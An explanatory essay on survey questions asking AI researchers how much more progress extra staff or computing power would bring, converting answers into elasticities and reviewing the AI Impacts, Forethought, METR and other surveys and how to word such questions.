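# Asking researchers how much faster extra staff or computing power would make their work, and how far to trust the answers

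## The question and the concepts behind it

Research takes people and, in many fields, equipment. To find out how much each contributes, economists can compare laboratories that had more of one or the other, run an experiment, or ask researchers what difference more of either would make. Asking costs the least. In AI research, the equipment is mostly computing power, or compute. Forecasters have become interested in asking researchers because their predictions depend on how far people and compute can substitute for each other.

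Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, proposed a version in three parts. Managers at AI companies would estimate how much more progress they would make with:

- (A) twice the researchers and the same compute;
- (B) twice the compute and the same researchers;
- (C) twice as much of both.

The proposal is one item on a wish list of data that AI companies could collect, and it doesn't define progress or the period over which to measure it.

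### Why forecasters want the answers

AI companies are passing research work to AI systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar shift. If this continues, research labour will become plentiful while the chips needed to run experiments stay scarce. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind the amount of code written and the number of experiments run, because research has many other bottlenecks.

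Whitfill and Wu (2025), *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, shows most clearly why this matters. If an AI system could replace a human AI researcher, better algorithms would let a company run more copies of it on the same chips, the copies would find still better algorithms, and the loop would repeat. If labour and compute are complements, so that neither is much use without the other, a fixed stock of chips limits research effort however many copies there are. Progress could then become explosive only if better algorithms made new ideas so much easier to find that a constant human staff would have produced an explosion anyway. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible. If labour can substitute for compute, for example through a cleverer choice of experiments, that limit disappears, and the outcome depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty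 of finding new ideas. They tried to determine which case holds from company data, but got opposite answers under two ways of counting compute.

Forecasts are also sensitive to the intermediate cases. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated returns to AI software research that looked high enough to support such a loop. When they allowed for a moderate compute bottleneck, the estimates fell by two-thirds, to below the threshold for the loop.

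Researchers already use survey answers in this kind of calculation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index added at least 15 per cent to research effort. The index combines many AI benchmarks. They use a fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's staff to estimate that each point recently added about 9 per cent, though they think the reported gain is very likely an overestimate. Whether this percentage rises or falls as AI labour multiplies depends partly on how much that labour can achieve without extra compute.

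The direct way to find out how much extra staff or compute would speed up research would be to give teams randomly chosen amounts of each and see what they achieve. Ho and Whitfill recommend something close to this for compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues call the full experiment expensive. They suggest using AI agents instead of extra human staff as a cheaper version, or surveying managers, which would be cheaper still.

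A survey of this kind collects counterfactual estimates, which are respondents' judgements of what would have happened had one thing been different. What people say about an imagined situation can differ from what they do or experience in a real one, a gap economists call hypothetical bias. Surveyors can measure each respondent's accuracy with seed questions, whose true answers they know or will learn. They can also compare the survey answers with logged data, the records an organisation already keeps of headcount, computing hours, experiments and results.

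### Inputs, progress and multipliers

Research labour means the work of human researchers and engineers, counted in people or hours of stated quality. Experimental compute is the computing power used for research experiments, not for final training runs or serving customers. This distinction is easy to lose because writers use "compute" in different ways. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses it for the chips that run automated researchers, while other writers mean the chips that train models or the chips that run experiments. A manager who takes "twice the compute" to mean a training run twice as large will probably give a high answer to part B, since a larger run makes a better model without any new research.

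A common measure of progress is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The training needed to match it fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of roughly 2.5 a year.

A multiplier is progress in the imagined case divided by progress in the actual case. If a team made four improvements of similar size last year and would have made six with more compute, the multiplier is 1.5. When progress compounds, the multiplier applies to the exponent. Suppose a lab normally triples its algorithmic efficiency in a year. At 1.5 times the pace, it would make eighteen months of progress in twelve and end the year with 3^1.5, or about 5.2, times its starting efficiency.

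### From a multiplier to an elasticity

A multiplier means little without the size of the input change that produced it, since 1.5 from twice the compute is a much stronger response than 1.5 from ten times the compute. An elasticity puts answers on a common scale by giving the percentage change in the pace of progress for a one per cent change in one input, with the others fixed. With an elasticity of 0.5, one per cent more compute raises the pace by about half a per cent. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes this value for research compute, so quadrupling the compute doubles the pace.

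If the elasticity stays constant over the range in question, progress is proportional to the input raised to that power, and a single answer is enough to recover it:

elasticity = log(multiplier) ÷ log(change in input)

If a manager expects 1.5 times the progress from twice the compute, the implied value is log 1.5 ÷ log 2 = 0.585, whatever the base of the logarithm. The formula also applies to cuts, so if someone expects half the progress from a fifth of the compute, the implied value is log 0.5 ÷ log 0.2, or 0.43.

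The formula assumes that each doubling brings the same gain, which may not be true, so its result should be read as an average over the whole imagined change.

Returns to scale describe how output changes when all inputs rise in the same proportion, as in part C. If doubling both staff and compute doubled the pace of progress, returns would be constant. A multiplier of 1.8 means decreasing returns, perhaps because the extra teams duplicate each other's work, and anything above 2 means increasing returns. Ho and Whitfill use "returns to R&D" for a broader idea, which is how far software efficiency eventually rises when research inputs double, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. A manager's answer to part C covers only the immediate gain in pace, so a forecaster needs other evidence on how quickly ideas become harder to find.

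### Substitutes and complements

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising organisation would change the ratio of two inputs if their relative price changed by one per cent. With an elasticity of 2, a one per cent rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads a lab to use about two per cent more compute per researcher. Inputs are called substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Kwa, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, compares complements to left and right shoes and substitutes to butter and margarine (Kwa, 2026).

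The consequences only become dramatic when one input grows very large. Economists usually write research effort as

effort = [½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where σ is the elasticity of substitution and the two halves are weights, set equal here for simplicity. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of labour times compute.) Starting from one unit of each input and adding labour alone gives these multipliers:

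| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the labour | 900 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 30 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 1.46 | 240 | no ceiling |

Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses the 0.83 case (ρ = −0.2) to set out the economists' argument for a bottleneck. On that assumption, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold.

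In the column for doubled labour, the answers to part A range only from 1.33 to 1.46, even though the assumptions behind them lead to very different futures. Probably few managers could tell these answers apart, which is a problem for anyone planning a survey. Parts B and C help because they determine the weights and returns to scale that the table assumes, but the survey question is still about a doubling, while the forecast is about a far larger increase.

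### Changing an input, removing a tool, forecasting a future

In Parts A to C, the respondent imagines changing the quantity of an input while everything else stays fixed. The input can also be reduced. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a lab with the usual compute but fewer researchers and much less working time. They argue that anyone who expects that lab to make far less progress should expect a lab with abundant fast AI researchers to make correspondingly more. The inference is a useful check on intuition, but it depends on the elasticity being similar in both directions. In the top row of the table, halving the labour would slow research by a factor of 1.5, while doubling it would speed research up by a factor of only 1.33.

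Questions about working without AI sound similar but measure something different. In its survey of technical workers, METR (2026) asked how many months respondents would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The answer is an uplift, the reported gain in a worker's speed or value from having AI tools. It concerns one person's output and does not account for the company's stock of chips. Kwa shows how much a forecaster could overestimate a company's speedup by treating the uplift as the company's multiplier, using exponents that Greenblatt suggested of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. With these exponents, an uplift of 2.83 for every researcher speeds up the whole research programme by a factor of only 1.77, and doubling the programme's pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

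METR also asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, a team would have to hire to replace them. The answer expresses the effect of losing AI as an amount of labour. METR expected this question to produce higher numbers because work loses efficiency when it is divided among people.

Even a question about work "without AI" has more than one correct answer, as METR (2026) explains in a note on how people switch between tasks. Suppose an engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four code changes, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a code change, so the engineer now completes four documents and eight code changes a day. The old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 1.5. The gain in value lies between the two, and is 1.41 if value is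 the square root of documents times code changes. If a code change instead takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, the three figures are 1.67, 3 and 2.24.

Questions about a conditional future are the hardest for respondents to answer. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five AI researchers considered a scenario in which 30 AI copies replace each employee and each copy thinks 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times the cognitive labour, while compute keeps growing at its usual rate. Some interviewees objected that a company with so much labour would use it to get more compute. This is a fair point about the future, but an answer that assumes faster growth in compute cannot be used as a labour elasticity. Other forecasts produce a probability instead of a multiplier, and an elasticity cannot be derived from that either. The *International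 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study on the chance of six years of AI progress fitting into two. Skilled generalist forecasters put it at 8 per cent, and forecasters' estimates rose to 18 per cent on the condition that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

These kinds of question easily end up in one questionnaire. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest asking staff, among other things, what percentage speed-up they get from AI tools on a given task and how much they expect those tools to speed up AI progress over the next six months. Both questions are reasonable, but averaging the answers would make no sense.

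### A faster pace, an earlier finish or a better result

"More progress" is also ambiguous because extra resources can speed up research overall, help one project finish sooner, or improve a project's result without changing its end date. Forethought's interviewers asked about each separately, first about finishing a large project the researcher had already completed sooner, then about its quality, and then about the pace of AI progress overall.

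People mix up a project's pace with its finishing date. At 1.5 times the pace, a twelve-month project takes eight months, a saving of a third. If a respondent says the project would go "50 per cent faster", that could mean it would take eight months, a multiplier of 1.5, or six months, a multiplier of 2. A speed-up in one project may also do little for a whole laboratory's pace if the team finishes early and then queues for the same chips as everybody else. Improvements in quality are even harder to express as a speed-up, because better documentation and fewer bugs may speed up later projects without changing the current project's finishing date.

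The pace of progress can also change over time. One of Forethought's interviewees expected three years' worth of progress to take 0.3 years in the imagined world, a multiplier of 10, but ten years' worth to take three or four years, a multiplier of about 3.

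## What researchers have been asked so far, and what they answered

The survey questions closest to parts A to C are ten years old. In its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, asked machine learning researchers to imagine a past decade with less of one input to research. For research labour, respondents had to imagine that "only half as much researcher effort had gone into AI research", for instance 500 researchers instead of 1,000, all of the same quality. They then gave a percentage in answer to the question "How much less progress in AI capabilities would you expect to have seen?"

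For the question about compute, respondents read that the cost of computing hardware had fallen by a factor of 20 in ten years, and imagined that it had fallen by a factor of only 5. For funding, they imagined academic and industry labs with half the money, such as $10 million a year for the average lab instead of $20 million. For two more questions, they imagined half as much effort put into training datasets and half as much progress in algorithms.

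AI Impacts did not define progress and told respondents to think of it as they naturally would. Each respondent saw three of the five questions, chosen at random, so each question drew only 59 to 71 answers. Respondents probably spent little time on them, since the organisers estimated in the introduction reproduced in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* that the typical respondent would finish the whole survey in 12 minutes.

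AI Impacts asked the questions again in 2022, but no longer specified that the fall in hardware cost took place over ten years. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 responses to the survey as a whole, a response rate of 17 per cent among recent authors at two leading machine learning conferences.

| Imagined change over the past decade | Median loss of progress, 2016 | Median loss, 2022 | Implied elasticity, 2016 | Implied elasticity, 2022 |
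|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the researcher effort | 30% | 25% | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Hardware cost falls 5-fold, not 20-fold | 50% | 60% | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Half the funding | 40% | 35% | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Half the effort on training data | 40% | 50% | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Half the progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A loss of 30 per cent is a multiplier of 0.7. If halving the number of researchers would have caused that loss, the elasticity is log 0.7 ÷ log 0.5, or 0.51. For hardware the denominator is log 0.25, because hardware at the end of the imagined decade costs four times as much as it really did, so a fixed budget buys a quarter of the compute. The last row is of little use to a forecaster because progress in algorithms comes from research and a lab cannot buy it directly.

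The researchers' share in progress seems to have fallen between the two rounds, from 30 to 25 per cent, while the hardware's share seems to have grown. That would fit a period in which much larger models gave impressive results. But the drop could easily be chance, because each question in 2016 got about 70 answers and people tended to answer in round numbers.

These elasticities also describe a whole field over ten years. A company that lost half its staff could still read everyone else's papers, so its progress might slow less than the field's would if every lab lost half its staff.

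The 2023 round was much larger, surveying 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) charts the results without stating the medians, and an appendix confirms that the survey asked about the same five inputs. Respondents again estimated that more expensive hardware would have reduced progress the most, while halving either researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have reduced it the least.

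The 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* treats the fairly even spread across the five inputs as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the main driver of AI progress. It is hard to draw that conclusion, or the opposite one, from the raw losses.

The hardware question ended with a fourfold difference in the input and the other questions with a twofold difference, so hardware could rank first even if progress responded equally to every input. In 2016, the elasticities for hardware and researchers were almost the same.

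### Do the answers fit together?

Labs spend most of their money on people and compute, so halving their funding should reduce progress about as much as halving both. With the 2016 elasticities, halving the number of researchers leaves 70 per cent of progress and halving compute leaves 71 per cent, so halving both leaves about 50 per cent. The same calculation for 2022 gives 47 per cent. Halving funding should then reduce progress by about 50 per cent in 2016 and 53 per cent in 2022, but the median answers were only 40 and 35 per cent.

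A forecaster could get either constant or clearly decreasing returns to scale from the same survey, depending on which answers they use. Adding the separate elasticities for researchers and hardware gives 1.01 in 2016 and 1.08 in 2022, so doubling both inputs would roughly double progress. If the answers about funding also hold for increases, doubling the money would multiply progress by only 1.67 or 1.54.

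The survey's design explains part of the gap. Each person was asked three of the five questions, so only one respondent in ten, or about 11 people in 2016, would have seen the questions on researchers, hardware and funding together. The medians therefore come from largely different groups. AI Impacts makes the same point about another mismatch in the 2022 survey, where respondents gave a narrower event a higher probability than a broader one. Even if everyone had answered every question, multiplying two medians would not necessarily give the median of the combined losses.

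A path of hardware prices also differs from a single quantity of compute, because in the imagined decade hardware starts at its true price and only gradually becomes four times as expensive as it really was. If prices fall steadily, a fixed budget still buys half the true amount of compute at the midpoint. If the pace of progress was otherwise constant and each year's pace depends on that year's compute, losing half the decade's progress would require an elasticity of about 1.15, and losing 60 per cent would require about 1.6.

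Those values look too high to use as the effect of compute alone. Respondents were probably also counting other effects of cheap hardware, such as the investment and new researchers it attracted, which would be a sensible way to answer the question.

The funding answers could be too small for a similar reason. If every lab in the world had half the money, salaries would probably fall, so the number of researchers would drop by less than half. Labs would also cut their least promising projects first.

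Some of the inconsistency probably comes from confusion. Grace and colleagues found many more answers of 0 and 100 per cent than they expected and suspected people had misunderstood the questions. Perhaps some respondents entered the progress that would remain instead of the progress lost. Also, no finite elasticity can be calculated from an answer of 100 per cent, so a few such answers would make an average of individual elasticities meaningless.

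The 2023 survey has a larger inconsistency on a different subject. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116. Different groups answered these two questions too, but randomly splitting thousands of people is unlikely to produce a 69-year gap. The AI Impacts answers are therefore reasonable evidence that researchers think both people and compute matter a great deal, but weak evidence for any particular elasticity.

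### Unlimited compute and a doubled budget

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked about an increase in compute instead of a cut. They surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. One question was how much AI progress would speed up if all researchers had unlimited computational resources, and 51.2 per cent expected the pace to at least double.

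These answers can't be used to calculate an elasticity, because an unlimited increase has no size to divide by. They are still relevant to whether compute can replace people. If the two are substitutes, unlimited compute should make progress unlimited too. Anyone who expects unlimited compute to less than double the pace must think that something else, presumably people or ideas, soon limits progress.

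Reading the answers that literally would be unwise. "100 per cent or more" could mean a doubling or a thousandfold increase, and respondents may not have thought through what "unlimited" means. The question also covers all compute, including enormous training runs as well as experiments. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not ask what an unlimited number of researchers would achieve, so there is nothing to compare the answers about compute with.

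For *Resource Democratization* (2024), Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in the United States in 2022 and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. About two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked in academia. They asked respondents what they would spend the extra money on first if the budget of their current or latest project doubled. More researchers, programmers or engineers were the choice of 52 per cent, while about a fifth chose compute and a similar share chose collecting or cleaning data.

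Their other answers were consistent with this. Ninety per cent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to their most significant recent project, compared with 52 per cent for large amounts of compute. They also reported rejecting and abandoning projects for lack of data or available researchers more often than for lack of compute. Still, 76 per cent had at least sometimes revised a project because they did not have enough compute.

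This seems to contradict the AI Impacts survey from the same summer, in which respondents thought that more expensive hardware would reduce progress much more than fewer researchers would. The answers probably differ because one question was about the whole field and the other about respondents' own projects. Researchers can believe that compute transformed AI and still prefer another colleague to more compute for their own work. When Gelles and colleagues asked about the field, 59 per cent strongly agreed that compute had driven the past decade's progress, while only 32 per cent strongly agreed that the number of researchers had.

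If respondents can move money freely between people and compute, their spending priorities are evidence about elasticities. The progress from an extra dollar spent on people is proportional to the labour elasticity divided by current spending on people, and the same holds for compute. Someone who spends three dollars on people for every dollar on compute, and would still hire first, must therefore believe that the labour elasticity is more than three times the compute elasticity. But 82 per cent of the academics used computers on their own premises, which their institutions had often already paid for, so they could want people first simply because their compute was free.

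The result is also a poor guide to leading AI companies. The heaviest users of compute worried most about having enough in future, and they more often changed their plans because they lacked it. Gelles and colleagues suggest that researchers choose methods to suit the compute they have or want, so someone with a small cluster may work on problems that need only a small cluster. Managers at a company with tens of thousands of chips might well rank their needs in the opposite order.

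### Nine hundred times the labour

In March 2024, Forethought interviewed current and former employees of leading AI companies, but only five people. They thought that 900 times the labour might make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast, which implies an elasticity between 0.10 (log 2 ÷ log 900) and 0.44 (log 20 ÷ log 900).

The individual answers vary more than this range suggests:

| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Speed-up of AI progress overall | Implied labour elasticity |
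|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "50% faster" | 1.5 over 3 years' worth of progress, 2 to 2.5 over 10, 3 over 30 | 0.06 to 0.16 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 over 5 years' worth | 0.18 |
| 3 | 8 to 11, perhaps far more | 20 over 60 years' worth | 0.44 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 over 3 years' worth, 2.5 to 3.3 over 10 | 0.13 to 0.34 |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 over 3 years' worth, 5 to 10 over 10 | 0.16 to 0.34 |

Researchers 1 and 5 expected a larger speed-up over longer periods, while researcher 4 expected a smaller one. A forecaster cannot tell from these answers whether the effect of extra labour grows or fades over time.

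Most interviewees said the main bottleneck was the time needed to run experiments. One said that experiments were already queueing for compute. They disagreed about how much more researchers could achieve with the same chips by thinking better. One argument for a large gain was that a few experiments probably produce most of the value, so choosing experiments better would help. Another was that small experiments take more time to code than to run, so extra labour could easily speed them up. One interviewee also pointed out that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, uses little compute.

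Others thought that competent researchers already chose their experiments well and that noise in the results limits how much anyone could improve on those choices. Results from small experiments can also fail to hold at larger scale. One interviewee noted that training a model on human feedback works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not have improved the much smaller GPT-1 and GPT-2. If many good ideas work only at large scale, extra staff could not find them without large amounts of compute.

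Forethought's interviewers asked follow-up questions about the gains from four improvements: experiments without bugs, better experiment design, smaller experiments where possible, and better allocation of staff and chips. Multiplying each person's four figures gives a rough check on their overall estimates of the speed-up. Researcher 1's figures multiply to 1.9, which fits that person's overall estimates. Researcher 5's multiply to only about 1.4 to 1.5, at most half of that person's lowest overall estimate. Researcher 3's multiply to at least 400, twenty times that person's overall estimate. The products need not match the overall estimates exactly, because the improvements overlap and most of the figures cover only the experimental part of a project. But mismatches this large suggest that at least some of the numbers were quick guesses, and the interviewees themselves stressed how uncertain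 they were.

If the labour elasticities of 0.42 and 0.51 from the AI Impacts survey held up to 900 times the labour, progress would be 17 to 33 times faster. Four of the five interviewees gave lower figures throughout. That would be expected if extra labour achieves less and less as compute runs short, although two such different groups might have disagreed anyway.

If labour and compute have equal weights, speed-ups of 2 to 20 times imply elasticities of substitution from 0.5 to about 0.93, which would make the two inputs complements. But a twentyfold speed-up is equally consistent with an elasticity of 1 and a weight of 0.44 on labour, in which case more labour could speed up the work without limit. To distinguish these possibilities, the interviewers would have had to ask the same people about a small change in labour as well as a huge increase.

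Forethought found the interviewees through its authors' professional networks and thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly fast AI progress. But the interviewees' figures are the only ones here for an increase in labour as large as the one forecasters worry about.

### Answers about working without AI

More recent questions have mostly been about AI tools. In late 2024 the forecasters behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, asked four researchers at leading AI companies by what factor AI assistance was speeding up algorithmic progress, compared with having no AI systems newer than 2022. The four answered about 1.1 to 1.2 for the company as a whole, and a fifth researcher later said 2.

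The pollsters thought the survey figures were too high. Judging by the other answers, at least two respondents had not understood the difference between speeding up people's work and speeding up the company's progress. With the labour exponent of 0.55 that Greenblatt suggested, speeding up the company's progress by a factor of 1.1 to 1.2 would require speeding up every researcher's work by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.4. A respondent who reported the second figure by mistake would roughly double the apparent gain.

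The fourfold productivity gain among Anthropic's staff comes from a staff survey in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document in which Anthropic reports its tests of that model. The card also gives examples of the model falling short of the company's research scientists and engineers. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research complains in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that it is unclear what "productivity uplift" means and how far Anthropic itself endorses the figure.

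Redwood Research offers one straightforward reading of the fourfold figure, in which Anthropic would do equally well if its technical staff had no AI but did four hours' work in every hour. On that reading, the figure measures the quantity of labour. Raised to the power 0.55, it implies that research overall would speed up by a factor of about 2.1. If staff were instead thinking of how much faster they finish the tasks they now give to AI, research would speed up by less.

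Averages of such answers can also depend heavily on one person. In Anthropic's survey about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, 16 staff reported productivity gains of 30 to 700 per cent. The mean gain was 152 per cent, which is 2.5 times the productivity. Without the highest answer, it would have been about 2.2 times.

None of these questions varies the amount of compute, so the answers cannot show how much a lab would gain from more chips. They could still help to estimate the labour elasticity if the same people reported both the uplift in their colleagues' work and the speed-up of the company's research. For example, if a fourfold uplift had doubled the pace of the company's research, the elasticity would be log 2 ÷ log 4, or 0.5. Respondents would have to distinguish the two quantities, which at least two people in the 2024 poll apparently did not do.

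## Writing the question and choosing who answers it

Careful wording can prevent some of this confusion. Parts A to C leave respondents to interpret a lot for themselves, including what "progress" means, so two managers who agree about how research works could still give very different numbers.

### What counts as progress

AI Impacts let respondents think of progress as they naturally would. That keeps a question short but is risky for calculating an elasticity, because extra compute may greatly speed up one kind of progress and hardly affect another.

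Output is easier to define, and a company can check answers against its records of how much code its staff merged and how many experiments they ran. But output can grow much faster than progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa points out that coding is only part of a researcher's job. Assuming that the new code is as good and concise as the old, he concludes that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic can achieve, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

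METR (2025) measured progress in effective compute in its questions for forecasters. The gain between two models is the factor by which the older model's developers would have had to increase their compute to match the newer one, using the algorithms of their time and given about three months to adapt. The definition is precise, but it combines better algorithms with larger training runs, so in part B a manager could count a larger training run as research progress.

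Algorithmic efficiency is a better measure for parts A to C because it leaves out the size of the training run. The question still has to specify which research it covers, since extra compute probably helps research on large models more than research on small ones. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of past growth in algorithmic efficiency that range from 1.5-fold a year, for the initial training of small models, to tenfold a year, for the whole process of making a model. Respondents can estimate a multiplier without knowing the true rate, because a multiplier only compares two rates, but they all need to have the same kind of work in mind.

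Measures of algorithmic efficiency don't capture some research, such as work on safety or on testing models. Teams that do this work can only judge how valuable their results are, which is hard to do.

### Speed and value in METR's survey

Between February and April 2026, METR tried out several wordings on 349 technical workers. More than a third were academics or PhD students, while only 48 were founders or managers. The survey was about AI tools, not extra staff or chips, but the problems it ran into would affect parts A to C as well. Respondents estimated:

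- how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI;
- how many months they would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's;
- how many copies of themselves, with the same skills and knowledge but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them;
- what fraction of their current value they could still produce without AI tools.

The first question is about speed and the other three are about value, which METR defined as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for the three value questions.

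METR expected a gap between speed and value because people take on extra tasks once AI makes them quick. It gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of the working week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Even if AI made no difference to the rest of the week, the week's tasks would have taken 3.9 times as long without AI. But the website adds little to the academic's research. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick. It was surprised that the gap was not larger.

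Using records to measure time saved has the same problem. METR (2026) used transcripts of coding sessions from January 2026 to estimate that AI had cut the time seven of its technical staff spent on assisted tasks by factors of about 1.5 to 13. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the true gain, because someone who does AI-assisted tasks ten times as fast probably doesn't create ten times as much value.

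The speed figure is usually, but not always, the higher one. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) derives this order for a person who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks to get the most value from it. METR notes that in practice people may misjudge where AI helps or spend time learning a new tool, which could reverse the order.

The same distinction applies to compute. Suppose a manager estimates how long last year's experiments would have taken on half the chips. If the chips were always busy, the answer is two years, which implies an elasticity of 1 even if some of those experiments contributed little. But a team with half the chips would have dropped its least useful experiments and run others at a smaller scale. The question should therefore be about how long the same progress would take, and respondents should assume that the team could change its plans.

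METR's questions about value also gave inconsistent results. Someone who can produce half their usual value without AI should need two months to match one month's work, so METR intended the fraction question to give roughly the reciprocal of the months question, but the implied gains differed noticeably. The fraction question produced the smallest gain, an average of 1.6 times, according to the Financial Times newsletter *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?* Perhaps people avoid very low fractions, while a number of months has no upper limit. The fraction question's wording should have raised the estimate, because it described AI tools becoming unavailable, and losing a tool one relies on is more disruptive than never having had it.

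A surveyor who asks parts A to C should use one format throughout. "A third less progress in the year" and "eighteen months instead of twelve" describe the same slowdown, but METR's results suggest that the same people would give different numbers in each format.

The question about copies didn't work as METR expected either. Its answers were not clearly higher than those to the months question, though they should have been, because several people need time to coordinate their work. Respondents may have ignored coordination, and managers who imagine twice as many researchers could easily do the same.

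Respondents differed over which value question was most intuitive, but METR got broadly similar results when it used each person's preferred version. METR removed only 10 of 359 respondents for poor data, but about two-thirds gave at least one answer that its checks flagged, most often an impossible division of their working time. METR also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

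One of the Financial Times writers answered the questions himself. He thought a month's work would have taken perhaps an extra week without AI, and that he could produce about 80 per cent of his value without it. Both answers imply a gain of about 25 per cent. But he also thought that two of the five days saved had gone into extras that readers might not have missed, so even a careful answer about value can include some work that was worth doing only with AI.

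### Whose progress, and what stays the same

A question about one finished project is easy to answer because the respondent remembers what held it up. However, that project may have depended unusually heavily on people or compute. It may also have got its extra chips from other projects, which would not lose any if the whole company's supply doubled.

A team's manager usually knows how many people and chips the team has. A question about a team should specify whether other teams get extra resources too, because the teams may all need the same reviewers or support staff. Forecasters mostly need an answer for the company, but few people know enough about the whole company to give one. An answer for the field also includes what labs learn from each other.

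A company's gain is not the sum of its employees' individual gains. The Financial Times describes records from 22,000 software developers. AI increased the amount of code they produced, but every later stage of work, including review and testing, took longer, and the number of incidents rose. Work could pile up in the same way if a lab doubled its researchers but not the people who review their work.

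"The same compute" is ambiguous at a company whose researchers use AI agents, because the agents need chips too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 report from OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If the number of researchers doubles but the compute for agents stays the same, each researcher has half as much AI help. The answer to part A would then understate what extra researchers with the usual tools could do. Forethought avoided this in its interviews by giving the imagined AI workers their own compute, in addition to the chips for experiments and training.

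The question should also fix the size of the company's largest model, because managers could otherwise assume, without noticing, either that it stays the same or that it grows with the compute supply. If the model doubles in size when compute doubles, each experiment may have to grow too, and the team might not be able to run more experiments than before. Whitfill and Wu found that labour and compute were substitutes in their basic model but complements in one that accounted for the size of leading AI models.

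Respondents also need to know how good the extra researchers are. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, estimated how productive American professors believe they are. Even after adjusting for field and other characteristics, they found that a professor at the 90th percentile expected to produce about 30 times as much from the same resources as one at the 10th. They consider this spread a plausible upper bound, but if it is even roughly right, a manager who imagines hiring stars will give a very different answer from one who imagines hiring recent graduates.

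A question about extra staff should specify that the new people have the same mix of skills and seniority as the existing staff. A real company that doubled its staff in a year might have to accept weaker candidates, but that would reflect the job market, not how much research depends on labour. Asking about identical copies of the current staff would also keep quality the same, but the copies would probably have many of the same ideas. The question should also specify whether engineers count as staff, since doubling the number of researchers may achieve little if they have to wait for the same engineers.

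Respondents should still allow for the extra work of coordinating a larger group. One of Forethought's interviewees suggested that extra researchers might create work for one another, such as reviewing each other's code, and that development can slow down as a project gains engineers. If respondents were told to assume perfect coordination, their answers would leave out one of the main reasons for decreasing returns.

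### Timing and size

Forethought's interviewees imagined that the change began immediately. A real lab that suddenly doubled its staff would spend months training the new people, and it would have to install any new chips. An answer that includes these delays is useful for planning next year's budget but underestimates the long-run effect of extra resources.

If the resources had been there for years, though, the company would have started the year with better methods, and the answer would include progress from earlier years. A reasonable compromise is to assume that the extra people and chips were ready on the first day of the year, but that the company knew only what it actually knew then.

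When a question is about the past, respondents know what happened and the surveyor can look up how many people and chips there were. Forecasters care more about the future, but a manager's answer about next year combines a belief about research with a guess about next year's technology. METR used the same wording to ask about the past and the future. The median respondent estimated a gain in value from AI of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. METR wants to survey the same people again to see whether the gains they report match the ones they expected.

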